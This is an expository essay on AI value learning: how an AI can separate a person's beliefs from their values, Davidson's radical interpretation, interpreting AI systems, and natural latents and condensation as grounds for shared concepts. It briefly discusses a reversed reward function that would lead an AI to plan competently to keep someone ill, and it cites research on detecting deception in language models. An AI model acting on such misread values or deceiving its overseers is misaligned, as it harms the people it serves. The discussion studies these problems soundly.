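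A gamble like Ramsey's could settle the question only if the person believes the stated odds. The AI could ask whether they would accept an even chance of full recovery or none in place of a certain partial recovery. That gamble is worth 5 on the neutral reading but only 3.33 on the hopeful one. However, if the person is indifferent between the two options, the hopeful reading still fits their answer if they privately give the gamble a 75 percent chance of success.

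### How to fix the numbers

One repair is to require utilities that are unbounded in both directions. Any c other than 0 would then make cU(A) + d negative for some proposition A, so the probabilities are unique. Broome complains that nobody has explained in intuitive terms what makes preferences unbounded. Having no best and no worst prospect is not enough. An AI with a finite list of someone's answers could never confirm that the condition holds, and it fails in Ana's example, where every value lies between 0 and 10.

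Another repair is to treat comparisons of probability as evidence in their own right. A reply in the discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions this option alongside unbounded utility. The AI asks the person whether full recovery or no recovery is more likely. The person would answer "neither" if the neutral reading is correct and "full recovery" if the hopeful one is.

A single judgement of this kind can be enough. Suppose the person considers A and B equally probable but prefers A. Any alternative reading must also make A and B equally probable, so cU(A) + d must equal cU(B) + d. Since U(A) and U(B) differ, c must be 0. The impartiality axiom's test for equal probability can't show that c is 0, because it applies only to propositions that the person ranks equally, and the probabilities of those propositions always change by the same factor.

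The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention that Bradley obtained a result similar to Savage's by adding structure to the set of prospects, without requiring preferences over every function from states to consequences.

Asking the person about probabilities is the most practical of these fixes, but it assumes that the AI understands the person's words. The AI may have to learn what those words mean as well as what the person values.

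### When people may be irrational

The uniqueness theorem assumes that an agent's preferences are perfectly coherent. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies what an AI can infer from behaviour without that assumption. It represents a person by a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. The AI is given exactly how the person would act in every situation and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

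Behaviour alone can't reveal what people value, because every reward function fits the behaviour given a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the AI does, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

The usual remedy in science is to prefer simpler hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair, and show that several absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. Suppose a friend of Ana's buys her the drug. These pairs all predict the purchase:

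- The friend wants nothing at all and follows fixed habits.
- The friend wants only to perform exactly the actions that they do perform, and succeeds every time.
- The friend wants to avoid exactly those actions, and fails every time.

Reversing both parts of a sensible pair produces a more worrying one. A friend who wants Ana to be well and plans fairly competently would behave identically to one who wants her to stay ill but plans so badly that every choice works against this aim. The program for the second friend is hardly any longer. An AI that adopted the reversed reward function would plan competently to keep Ana ill.

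Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible pairs are much more complex than the absurd ones, but they support this only informally. A sensible pair has to specify every bias precisely. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the pair would have to account for why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and even with the order of questions, and long efforts to find a simple rule for separating goals from mistakes have failed.

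One objection to the conjecture is that human behaviour is itself very complex, so a complex pair might still be the shortest way to generate it. The informal arguments may also prove too much. One could describe the universe by leaving the laws of physics empty and listing everything that ever happens as "initial conditions", yet few people conclude that simplicity doesn't help in finding the laws. These objections are fair, but they don't rule out the reversed pair, because simplicity gives at most a slight reason to reject it.

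Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want, or what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot learn these from observing behaviour. They think people must already share such assumptions, because people often agree about each other's motives. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a follow-up, distinguishes between attributing preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences and doing so in order to predict what people will do. An AI could predict the friend's shopping equally well with any of the pairs, but it needs the right one to act on the friend's behalf.

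Jeffrey and Bolker's theory excludes the reversed pair because it assumes that a person prefers whatever has the higher desirability. The AI can use this only if it also assumes that people's answers mostly express their preferences. That is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind, but it is modest, and it leaves only the choice among the readings that the uniqueness theorem allows.

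### Asking about propositions

Asking people about propositions has an advantage over asking them about worlds, since they can answer the questions. Savage's theorem gives a unique utility function only if someone ranks far more acts than is realistic, as Demski notes in the follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*.

But the questions that people find easiest to answer also depend most on their beliefs:

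| Question | Can a person answer it? | Do beliefs affect the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Would you rather Ana took the drug or had counselling? | Easily | Strongly, through the chance that each works |
| Would you rather she took the drug and stayed ill, or had counselling and recovered? | Easily | Only through what the person expects recovery and illness to be like |
| Which of these two complete histories of the universe is better? | No | No |

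Questions like the one in the middle row make value learning easier because they state the outcome, so the person doesn't have to forecast it, and leave out nearly everything else. The AI can combine them with separate questions about probability.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows that under certain conditions an AI can separate a person's goals from their beliefs, even if the beliefs are false. In the paper's model, people compare short stretches of behaviour. In one example, a robot on a grid is looking for treasure on the right. A person prefers that it step left because they wrongly believe that the left edge leads round to the right. An AI that assumes the person knows the grid will infer that they like the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each stretch by the rewards within it plus the person's own estimate of what will follow. The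 left edge then gets a high estimate but no extra reward, so the AI attributes the error to the person's beliefs and not to their goals.

The method works because a person expects the same future after any two stretches of events that end in the same state. Hopes about what happens next therefore cancel out when the person compares "Ana takes the drug and is then well" with "Ana goes without the drug and is then well". If the person is indifferent between the two, the drug has no value of its own to them. In simulations, the method efficiently recovered the reward function from people with mistaken beliefs.

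Their theorem has two conditions that Ana's case may not meet. It assigns rewards to a known list of states and actions, so someone must already have found the level at which values apply. It also assumes that people expect a stretch of behaviour to have no effect on how often each state occurs in the long run, but a lasting recovery is such an effect.

An AI also has to separate people's values from their beliefs about the past. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes that an AI should interpret people's feedback as being about what they believed it had done. If Ana's friend praises the AI because she wrongly thinks Ana has recovered, the praise is evidence that the friend values recovery, but little evidence about the value of what the AI actually did. To interpret the praise this way, the AI needs a model of the friend's beliefs, which it has to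 get from a source other than her praise.

Once an AI has separated some of a person's beliefs from some of their values, it can reuse them. De Font-Reaulx argues that human values have a rational structure that lets an AI infer some of them from others. For example, an AI that knows why someone wants Ana to take one drug can predict what they will think of another drug without asking them.

### Demski's case against the division

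In *Policy Alignment* (2018), Demski argues that an AI should not try to separate beliefs from values. Demski's example is an agent that cares only about love and ignores all evidence that love isn't real. The agent may consider a loveless world extremely improbable, or it may not care what happens in one. It would make the same choices either way, so Demski doubts there is a fact about which description is correct.

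Demski proposes that the AI should do what the person would want, given both the person's beliefs and values. The AI considers propositions such as "the AI sees this evidence and then takes this action", and picks the action whose proposition the person would rank highest. The neutral and hopeful readings produce the same rankings, so the AI picks the same action under either.

If the person trusts the AI on medical questions, the AI may still avoid giving Ana a useless drug. Given that the AI has read the trials and advises against the drug, the person might put its chance of working at 0.3 instead of 0.9. The drug is then worth 3 to them and counselling 5, so the AI chooses counselling. If they distrust the AI and would still put the chance at 0.8, the drug is worth 8, and the AI provides it while expecting it to fail. An AI that used the person's values with its own beliefs would choose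 counselling in both cases.

Demski thinks an AI should defer to people when they disagree sharply and have no time to find out who is correct, because the AI's confidence alone gives people no reason to trust it. One commenter objected that an AI that knew the winning lottery numbers but couldn't explain how it knew them should still buy the ticket. Demski replied that this depends on whether people have good reason to think the AI is reliable about lottery tickets. If they do, they will approve of the policy and the AI will buy the ticket. The commenter also worried that an AI that can explain its plan could change people's beliefs, and so influence the standard it is supposed to meet.

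The commenter suggested that beliefs and values must really differ, because new information changes probabilities and leaves idealised utilities alone. That is true, but it doesn't show which reading is right. On both the neutral and the hopeful reading, evidence changes the probabilities of Ana's three outcomes but not their values, and the two readings still give the same preferences after every observation. The comparative judgements of probability described earlier are better evidence for separating beliefs from values, although someone who shares Demski's doubts could ask why those judgements should count as the person's real beliefs.

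The reason to separate beliefs from values is stronger when an AI serves several people. Suppose Ana's mother wants her to move to Leeds and her brother wants her to stay at home. Each values the result they want at 10 and the other at 0. The mother thinks the drug would give Ana a 0.9 chance of moving, the brother thinks it would give her a 0.9 chance of staying, and both think the chances are even without it. Each therefore values the drug at 9 and doing without it at 5, so they agree that she should take it. But their agreement rests on contradictory beliefs. If the real chance that she moves after taking the drug is q, the drug is worth 10q to the mother and 10(1 − q) to the brother. These values add up to 10, so the drug can't be worth more than 5 to both.

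Broome proves a general result of this kind for groups whose members' preferences are unbounded and sufficiently independent of one another. If such a group's preferences are coherent and match its members' preferences wherever they all agree, then the group and its members must all assign the same probabilities. An AI that serves people with different beliefs therefore has to overrule some of their unanimous preferences or give up coherence. To recognise that it should overrule the family's agreement about the drug, it has to know what each of them expects the drug to do.

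## Finding out what an agent's sentences mean from its preferences

In every method of value learning so far, the learner already knew which propositions the person was ranking. Suppose instead that it doesn't understand the agent's language and sees only which sentences the agent would rather have true. In *Problems of Rationality* (2004), the philosopher Donald Davidson describes how an interpreter could start from such preferences and work out what the agent believes and wants, and what its sentences mean. The procedure comes from his 1980 essay "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action". He meant it to show how belief, desire and meaning depend on one another, not to explain how people learn languages.

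### Why Jeffrey's theory suits the task

Whether someone assents to a sentence depends on what they take it to mean and what they believe. If a stranger assents to a foreign sentence while it is raining, the sentence might mean "it is raining", or it might mean "it is sunny" and the stranger is badly mistaken. Choices also depend on two things, belief and desire. Ramsey's method separates belief from desire, but only for people whose language the experimenter already understands.

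Davidson's evidence is the agent's preference that one sentence be true rather than another. An interpreter can detect this preference without knowing what either sentence means.

Ramsey's gambles would not work here, because an interpreter cannot recognise "you win a horse if the coin lands heads" as a bet without already understanding much of the language. The interpreter would also have to know that the agent thinks the coin decides the prize and doesn't care how the coin lands apart from the prize. Savage's theory has a similar problem, because the interpreter would have to know which sentences describe states and which describe consequences.

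In Jeffrey's theory, probability and desirability both apply to propositions, and the conditions on preference mention only how propositions combine through "and", "or" and "not". Davidson therefore replaces the propositions with sentences. The interpreter must then find the agent's words for "and", "or" and "not" before using the theory.

### Finding the first word

Suppose the agent's language contains the sentences "sora" and "velt", and a word "blick" that joins sentences. The interpreter sees the first column of this table and knows that the agent prefers the sentences in this order. The other columns show what it hopes to discover:

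| Sentence | Meaning | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| sora | Ana recovers | 10 |
| velt | Ana takes the medicine | 8 |
| sora blick (sora blick sora) | Ana does not both recover and not recover | 5 |
| velt blick velt | Ana does not take the medicine | 4 |
| sora blick sora | Ana does not recover | 0 |

"Blick" means "not both". Logicians call this connective the Sheffer stroke, and they can define "and", "or" and "not" from it alone. Joining a sentence to itself with "blick" gives its negation, and joining the sentence to that negation gives a tautology.

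The averaging formula implies that a sentence and its negation can't both rank above the tautology or both rank below it. The interpreter therefore looks for a connective that fits this pattern for every sentence. Davidson also requires that the supposed negations do not all rank equally, because a connective that always produced a tautology would also fit the pattern.

He reached this test on his third attempt, according to Rabinowicz's *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*. The first attempt tried to identify "neither … nor" using the rule that an agent prefers one sentence to another exactly when it prefers the second's negation to the first's. This rule fails for ordinary preferences. Suppose that the tautology has a desirability of 0, "Ana gets home safely" has a probability of 0.9 and a desirability of 1, and "Ana wins a prize" has a probability of 0.1 and a desirability of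 9. Their negations then have desirabilities of −9 and −1. The agent prefers the prize to the safe journey but also prefers no prize to an unsafe journey, which the rule forbids.

Davidson hoped to apply the rule only to sentences that are probabilistically independent, meaning that the truth of one does not change the probability of the other. Rabinowicz replies that preferences alone may not reveal which sentences are independent. The rule would still fail with this restriction, because Ana's journey and her prize could be independent.

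The second attempt tried to identify "one or the other but not both" by assuming that its value lies between the values of its parts. The logician Stig Kanger showed Davidson that this assumption is false. Suppose Ana might take only the first of two medicines, only the second, or both, with equal probability, and that these outcomes are worth 10, 8 and 0. Then "she takes the first" is worth 5 and "she takes the second" is worth 4, but "she takes exactly one" is worth 9, which is more than either.

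### Objections to the test

Rabinowicz shows that the third test also accepts connectives it should reject. If "blick" means "neither … nor", the supposed tautology is a contradiction. The agent does not rank contradictions, so no comparison can violate the test. He fixes the test by requiring the agent to rank the supposed tautology.

"Blick" might also mean something like "it is improbable that both", whose truth does not depend only on whether the two sentences are true. Someone can deny that it is improbable that Ana both recovers and moves to Leeds without holding that she will do both. An interpreter who also knew which sentences the agent holds true or false could therefore rule out this meaning, but Davidson's later procedure uses only preferences.

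The method is also circular, because the interpreter uses the averaging formula to find the connective but can't check that the agent's preferences satisfy Jeffrey and Bolker's conditions until it has found the connective. An agent that ranked every sentence by the worst way it could be true would not follow the formula. Rabinowicz suggests that the interpreter could guess what "blick" means and keep the guess if the whole ranking then satisfies the conditions. This is reasonable, since a wrong guess would probably produce violations somewhere in a large ranking.

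### From a ranking to numbers

Once the interpreter has identified the connectives, it can compare the probabilities the agent assigns to sentences. Suppose "dorn" is another sentence worth 8, the same as "velt", but the agent ranks "not dorn" below "not velt". The agent must then consider "dorn" more probable, because its prospects as a whole are worth 5, and the more probable a sentence worth 8 is, the worse its negation has to be to keep the average at 5. If "not dorn" is worth 2 and "not velt" is worth 4, the formula for recovering probabilities from desirabilities gives "dorn" a probability of (5 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.5 and "velt" a probability of (5 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.25.

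Enough comparisons fix the numbers as far as Bolker's uniqueness theorem allows. Davidson considers the remaining freedom appropriate. This freedom matters more for an AI that combines the agent's values with its own beliefs.

Rabinowicz's most serious objection is that no language has enough sentences for Bolker's theorem. Even a language with a sentence for every toss in an endless series of coin tosses can't have one for every infinite collection of tosses, because there are more such collections than finite strings of words. He gives a proof by the logician Sten Lindström that an algebra with no more elements than a language has sentences can't be both complete and atomless, as the theorem requires. Rabinowicz concludes that the project as Davidson states it is "doomed from the start", though an approximate version might still work if someone proved that the theorem holds approximately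 for a rich enough language.

Joyce's defence of atomlessness suggests another solution. If the agent's ranking can be coherently extended to a complete, atomless algebra, the theorem applies to the extension. But several extensions might fit the same ranking and produce different numbers. The interpreter would then have to treat the numbers as estimates, as it would anyway with a finite set of observations.

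### From numbers to meanings

The interpreter may now know that "sora" has a desirability of 10 and a probability of 0.5 without knowing that it is about Ana. The interpreter can infer some of the language's structure from patterns among the sentences the agent believes. For example, an agent that is sure of "a is b" and "a is tall" should also be sure of "b is tall", which helps the interpreter find the word for "is" in the sense of identity.

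Davidson's interpreter connects sentences to the world by watching what changes the agent's probabilities. If the agent gives a sentence a high probability when the coffee is ready and a low one when it isn't, the sentence probably means "the coffee is ready".

Interpreting sentences about things nobody can directly observe depends on what the agent treats as evidence for them. Suppose a learner says "that's a cow" when looking at a bull. The learner may have mistaken the bull for a cow, or may use "cow" for bulls too. Davidson suggests finding the learner's word for "udder" and checking whether they expect to see one on the animal.

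The same method could help to tell whether "sora" means "Ana recovers" or "Ana seems well". If the agent's probability for "sora" falls when it learns that Ana has been pretending to be cheerful, then "sora" does not just mean that she seems well.

The interpreter ends up with a theory of truth, a form Davidson adapted from the logician Alfred Tarski. The theory is a finite set of rules about words and grammar that yields, for every sentence, a statement such as "'sora' is true if and only if Ana recovers".

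### Charity

This method works only if the interpreter assumes that the agent is largely rational and largely right, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. The interpreter already assumed that the agent is largely rational when using the averaging formula to find "blick". The interpreter assumes that the agent is largely right when taking a sentence that the agent believes when it rains to mean "it is raining".

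Davidson admits it is hard to say exactly where agreement matters most, but he gives more weight to agreement about what everyone can see than about what is hidden, and more to agreement about general laws than about particular cases. In *The Folly of Trying to Define Truth* (1996), he argues that the conditions that typically cause us to hold a sentence true are the conditions under which it is true. An agent can therefore make occasional mistakes but can't be wrong about nearly everything.

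The philosopher W. V. Quine, whose work on translation inspired Davidson's, had a more flexible version of charity. As Rabinowicz explains, Quine's translator imagines being in the speaker's situation and attributes the beliefs that would be natural there. Davidson seems less willing to let the speaker's beliefs differ from the interpreter's in this way.

When someone says that the ghosts are happy, an interpreter that tries only to make the speaker right might take the sentence to mean that the family is at peace. An interpreter that imagines growing up among people who honour ghosts could instead accept that the speaker means ghosts and is mistaken.

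Davidson extends charity to values. The interpreter should attribute needs and values that it shares, or can imagine sharing if it had the agent's history. This rules out interpreting Ana's friend as someone who wants her ill and always plans badly. But it biases the interpreter against finding values unlike its own, which could be a serious fault in an AI that does not start with human values.

### The same sentences with different referents

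Even if the interpreter knows exactly when every sentence is true, it may not know what the individual words refer to. Quine argued for this in the 1960s, and Hilary Putnam gave a general version of the argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Suppose Ana and Ben are brother and sister, with no other siblings, and consider only sentences about the two of them:

| | Usual reading | Swapped reading |
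|---|---|---|
| "Ana" refers to | Ana | Ben |
| "Ben" refers to | Ben | Ana |
| "recovers" applies to | anyone who recovers | anyone whose sibling recovers |
| "Ana recovers" is true when | Ana recovers | Ana recovers |

On the swapped reading, "Ana" refers to Ben and "recovers" means "has a sibling who recovers", so "Ana recovers" is still true exactly when Ana recovers. An interpreter can do the same with any one-to-one reshuffling of objects by changing every predicate to match. Every sentence is then true in the same possible worlds as before, so no evidence about the agent's preferences or beliefs can favour either reading.

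Davidson accepted that reference is indeterminate in this way and thought this was harmless. He seems to be right about desirabilities. If a proposition is a set of worlds, "Ana recovers" is the same proposition on both readings, so it has the same value. An AI that brought about the right worlds would serve the person equally well on either reading.

Other reinterpretations do change the proposition. An interpreter who watches what causes the agent's beliefs can tell that the earlier table is about Ana's medicine and not a farmer's harvest, but can't rule out a reading that fits every case observed so far and differs from the correct one in later cases. For example, "Sora" might mean "Ana recovers before 2050, or moves to Leeds after that". An interpreter working before 2050 could reinterpret the agent's other sentences to fit this reading, and an AI that adopted it would eventually pursue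 the wrong goal.

### Lewis on natural meanings

David Lewis, who also worked on radical interpretation, replied that some interpretations are better than others even when they fit the agent's behaviour equally well. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he argued that some properties are more natural than others because they mark real similarities between things. The basic properties of physics are the most natural, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the basic ones. Other things being equal, an interpreter should prefer more natural meanings. "Recovers" would then be a better candidate meaning than "recovers before 2050 or moves to Leeds after that".

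Putnam's answer to such proposals was that if someone adds "words refer to natural things" to their theory, an interpreter can reinterpret the words "refer" and "natural" too. Lewis replied that an interpretation has to satisfy the constraint itself, whether or not anyone has stated it, and not just make a sentence stating it come out true. This reply succeeds if there are objective facts about naturalness, so a critic would have to deny that there are any.

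Naturalness helps less with concepts such as depression, whose boundary is partly conventional. "All of Ana's symptoms remit" might have a shorter definition than what the person means by "Ana recovers". Charity and further questions would then have to outweigh naturalness, and Lewis's proposal does not give exact weights.

### Interpreting an AI system

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies this tradition to the reverse problem of people interpreting an AI. He wants to know which propositions a system believes and which it has as goals. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, since "kill" and "humans" appear in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". His proposed test is thought logging, a running record of a system's most important beliefs, goals and probabilities.

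Davidson's interpreter works only from outward behaviour and the circumstances that cause it. Lewis allowed the interpreter to know every physical fact about the agent. Chalmers adds a third starting point, the computational facts, which for a neural network include its structure, weights and activity. Researchers can know nearly all of these facts about an AI, but an AI interpreting a person has no comparable record of the person's brain.

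One method trains a probe, a small program that predicts from a network's activity whether a proposition is true. Chalmers describes an experiment in which probes could identify the pieces on the board from the activity of a network trained to play the board game Othello. When researchers changed the activity that represented one piece, the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the activity represents the board. But researchers have to choose each proposition in advance, and the method doesn't obviously extend from beliefs to goals.

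An AI's behaviour is also hard to interpret when its goals are unknown. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can make reasonable guesses about an animal's drives, such as hunger and fear, and so infer its beliefs from its behaviour. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. A model that only converses has no clear distinction between acting and speaking, so when it contradicts itself, there may be no separate action to show which statement it believes. Davidson meant his procedure for cases where belief and desire are both unknown, but it needs stable preferences to start from.

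Chalmers divides theories of what a mental state represents into those based on use, meaning the behaviour and further processing that the state leads to, and those based on information, meaning what the state correlates with in the world. He places the theorems of decision theory with theories of use, and notes that use often leaves the content indeterminate. This fits Davidson's procedure well, because preferences belong to use. An interpreter can identify the logical connectives and the strengths of the agent's beliefs and desires from its preferences, within the limits of Bolker's theorems, but can't tell from them that "sora" is about Ana. For that, the interpreter needs to see what causes the agent's beliefs, and needs charity and perhaps naturalness to choose among the remaining readings.

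## Conditions under which two agents' concepts must correspond

Davidson's interpreter needed charity to choose among the readings that fitted the evidence. Sometimes there is no such choice to make, because two agents who expect the same observations must have matching variables in their models. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when this happens in *Natural Latents*. The theorem doesn't involve values, but if it covers the concepts people care about, it guarantees a correspondence between a person's concepts and an AI's.

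### Two explanations of the same observations

Suppose the person and the AI each have a probabilistic model of Ana's daily notes on her sleep, mood and energy. Her March notes are X₁ and her June notes are X₂. The person explains both with a latent variable H, whether Ana had recovered by the spring. The AI explains both with a latent variable K, the detailed state of her sleep, mood and energy on 1 May.

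Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two models assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent variable accounts for the whole connection between the observations. They then ask when the person can be sure that the value of K determines the value of H, whatever latent variable the AI uses.

The answer depends on two properties. A latent variable *mediates* between observations if they are independent once its value is fixed:

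P(x₁ and x₂ | K) = P(x₁ | K) × P(x₂ | K).

Wentworth and Lorell's example is a die with an unknown bias. A run of sixes makes another six more likely, because it is evidence that the die is loaded. Once you know the exact bias, you can learn nothing more about the next roll from the earlier ones.

A latent variable is *redundant* if each observation alone is enough to determine it. If you cut a photograph of a bicycle into small patches, you can tell the bicycle's colour from any one of them.

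A natural latent has both properties. In a gas at equilibrium, for example, you can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk, so the temperature is redundant. Once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about the molecules' motions in one chunk from their exact motions in a distant chunk, so the temperature also mediates.

### Why the match is guaranteed

The main step in the proof is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose the March notes and the June notes each show whether Ana has recovered, so the two readings always agree. Now suppose some value of K left a 50 percent chance that she has recovered. Because K is a mediator, the two sets of notes would be independent given that value, and the readings would disagree half the time. They never disagree, so no such value exists. The same argument rules out any probability p strictly between 0 and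 1, because independent readings would disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). K therefore determines whether Ana has recovered.

For the converse, Wentworth and Lorell point out that the AI could use the March notes as its latent variable, because once those notes are fixed they can't vary and so are independent of the June notes. The AI could equally use the June notes. If H must be a function of whatever mediator the AI picks, it must be a function of each set of notes alone, which makes it redundant. Wentworth and Lorell already require H to mediate, so they conclude that the guarantee holds if and only if H is a natural latent. If both agents use natural latents over the same observations, each latent determines the other.

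Transferring a single concept depends on redundancy, because the first half of the proof doesn't use the assumption that H mediates. The person's concept of recovery has to be readable from March alone and from June alone, but it doesn't have to explain everything the two have in common.

The theorem guarantees only that some function computes recovery from what the AI stores. That function may be complicated, and the AI may never compute it. An AI that stores only the March notes, for example, has no concept of recovery in the ordinary sense, though someone could compute recovery from those notes. Wentworth and Lorell expect efficient minds to represent the natural latent itself, though they don't prove this. A natural latent contains the least information that any mediator can contain, so a system with little room to carry information from one observation to the next should tend to represent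 it. It also contains the most information that any redundant variable can contain, so a system that must not rely on any single input should tend to track it.

### A thousand coin flips

Real observations seldom determine anything exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss and zero is certainty. If the mediator leaves ε₁ bits of the connection between the observations unexplained, and each observation leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable, then the mediator leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about that variable.

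In one example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε₁ is 0. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits, and a more careful calculation lowers that limit to 0.058. The actual figure is about 0.04.

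Nearly all of this doubt comes from coins that are almost fair. The median is practically certain for a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, but equally likely to go either way for one that lands heads 50 percent of the time.

An average can hide this difference, which would matter for Ana. An AI whose latent variable leaves an average of 0.12 bits of doubt about her recovery might be about 98 percent sure in every state, or it might be certain in 88 percent of cases and completely unsure in the other 12 percent, perhaps those where some symptoms have improved and others have not. The average also depends on how often each case occurs, so if the AI chose treatments that made the unclear cases common, it could rise towards a full bit.

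### When a natural latent exists

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. According to Wentworth and Lorell, an exact one exists only if the observations are independent given some fact that each of them determines. Suppose X₁ and X₂ record whether Ana slept well on two different nights, and they match 80 percent of the time. Every combination is possible, so no fact can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Since the two are still correlated, they have no exact natural latent.

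Longer records show more reliably whether Ana has recovered. Suppose each day is good with probability 0.7 if she has recovered and 0.3 if she has not, and the days are otherwise independent. Judging from one day would be wrong 30 percent of the time. Judging from the majority of days would be wrong 5 percent of the time with 15 days and less than 0.1 percent of the time with 61. Recovery is therefore a good approximate natural latent over two-month periods but a poor one over single days. Wentworth and Lorell use the same method on the die, grouping 1,000 rolls into two batches of 500.

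In these figures, recovery is a hidden condition that makes each day better. The AI's model of Ana has no such condition, because in that model her sleep, energy and mood affect one another directly. Another of Wentworth and Lorell's examples shows that she could still have a natural latent. Their example is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. If one feature of the state almost never changes over a long period while everything else gets thoroughly mixed, that feature is an approximate natural latent between the start and end of the period.

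Ana's bad nights, tiredness and low mood could keep one another going, as could good nights, energy and better mood. "Ana has recovered" could then refer to the second pattern, even if depression is not a single hidden cause. Suppose the two patterns are equally likely and easy to recognise. If she has a 2 percent chance of switching patterns between March and June, knowing the pattern in one month leaves about 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the other. With a 20 percent chance, it leaves 0.72 bits. If her symptoms drift without settling into either pattern, "recovered" may not refer to anything stable.

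The theorem requires that the observations determine the latent variable, at least approximately. An earlier version of the theory allowed stochastic latents, whose values the observations only make more or less probable, but its guarantees were weaker. In the forum version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell say they thought they had proved that a deterministic natural latent exists wherever an approximate stochastic one does. They later found a fatal flaw in the proof, and the question is still open. Some concepts that people can only infer probabilistically might therefore have no deterministic substitute, in which case the theorem would not cover them.

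### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation deals with whole systems of concepts. Demski's 2025 essay *Condensation* explains the theory by comparing condensation with compression. Compression makes a complete record as short as possible, which can leave it jumbled and unreadable. Condensation organises a record so that people can answer questions from it while reading as little as possible.

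Demski describes an information desk with a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The score is the amount of text fetched, and lower is better.

Suppose the questions are about Ana's sleep, mood and energy, and that each has four equally likely answers, two good and two bad. Either all three answers are good or all three are bad, with equal probability, and which of the two good or bad answers applies is independent for each question. An answer then contains two bits, one about whether Ana has recovered and one about a detail. Here are three ways to organise the notebooks, with the number of bits the clerk has to fetch:

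| | One question | Two questions | Three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate notebook for each full answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Recovery in a shared notebook, each detail in its own | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The last row is the best possible in every column, which Eisenstat calls a perfect condensation. Someone who cared only about the length of the whole record would have no reason to prefer it to the second row, since both take four bits. The only reason to give recovery its own notebook is that someone might ask a question that needs just part of the record.

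Eisenstat's objectivity theorem (Theorem 6.8 in his paper) gives conditions under which two agents who organise the same answers must have similar concepts. A concept is a notebook together with every notebook whose tags include all of its tags plus others. If both agents have perfect condensations, each concept of one determines the corresponding concept of the other. For imperfect systems, the theorem limits how many bits of uncertainty about one agent's concept remain, given a suitable set of the other agent's notebooks. That set may have to be a little larger than the corresponding concept, because some of the information may be in neighbouring notebooks.

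The limit is low when two conditions hold. First, people must be able to work out the first agent's concept from only some of the answers it bears on, which resembles redundancy. Second, the second agent's notebooks must have no connections except those explained by notebooks with wider tags, which resembles mediation. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) shows that a score close to the minimum guarantees both conditions, but that the conditions guarantee such a score only if the first is made stronger. A measure of efficient storage could therefore be used as evidence that two agents' concepts correspond.

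A natural latent is a simple case of condensation, with one shared notebook and a separate one for each answer. Condensation can also have concepts that concern only some of the questions. Suppose Ana's sleep and energy improve or worsen together but her mood varies independently. No natural latent covers all three, because her mood carries no information about the other two. A good condensation would have one notebook for whatever sleep and energy share and another for mood. This describes Ana more accurately than a single concept of recovery, but the person would then have to decide which combinations of the two count as recovery. Condensation also keeps details that matter to only one question, which natural latents leave out.

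One of the limits Demski describes is that perfect condensation can be impossible, even approximately. For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed, and the questions are how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Any two answers determine the third, so all three together contain two bits. But any two answers are independent, so there is no fact that a shared notebook could usefully hold. Keeping each answer in a separate notebook takes three bits for all three questions, and every alternative requires more bits for some smaller set of questions.

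The theory also ignores how much computing it takes to work out the answers. An AI that has to answer quickly might organise its knowledge differently from one that only has to minimise how much it reads. Demski finds the rule about tags somewhat artificial.

### From matching variables to values

If the person's variable H is a function of the AI's variable K, every bridge probability is 0 or 1 once K is fixed. Suppose K has four possible values, and Ana has recovered in the first two. The AI predicts that a sleep programme would lead to these values with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. The chance of recovery is then 0.6. Since recovery is worth 10 and its absence 0, the programme has a desirability of 6.

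To find the function, the AI needs to know the rule the person uses to infer recovery from Ana's notes. It can then check, for each value of K, whether the notes it would expect count as recovery under that rule. The theorem guarantees that this check will give a consistent result, but the AI has to learn the rule from the person, as it would have had to learn the bridge probabilities.

The AI still needs the screening assumption that its finer distinctions make no difference to value. Natural latents can make this assumption less plausible because they keep only what many observations have in common. For example, someone might care a great deal about a single conversation with Ana that left no trace in the rest of her life.

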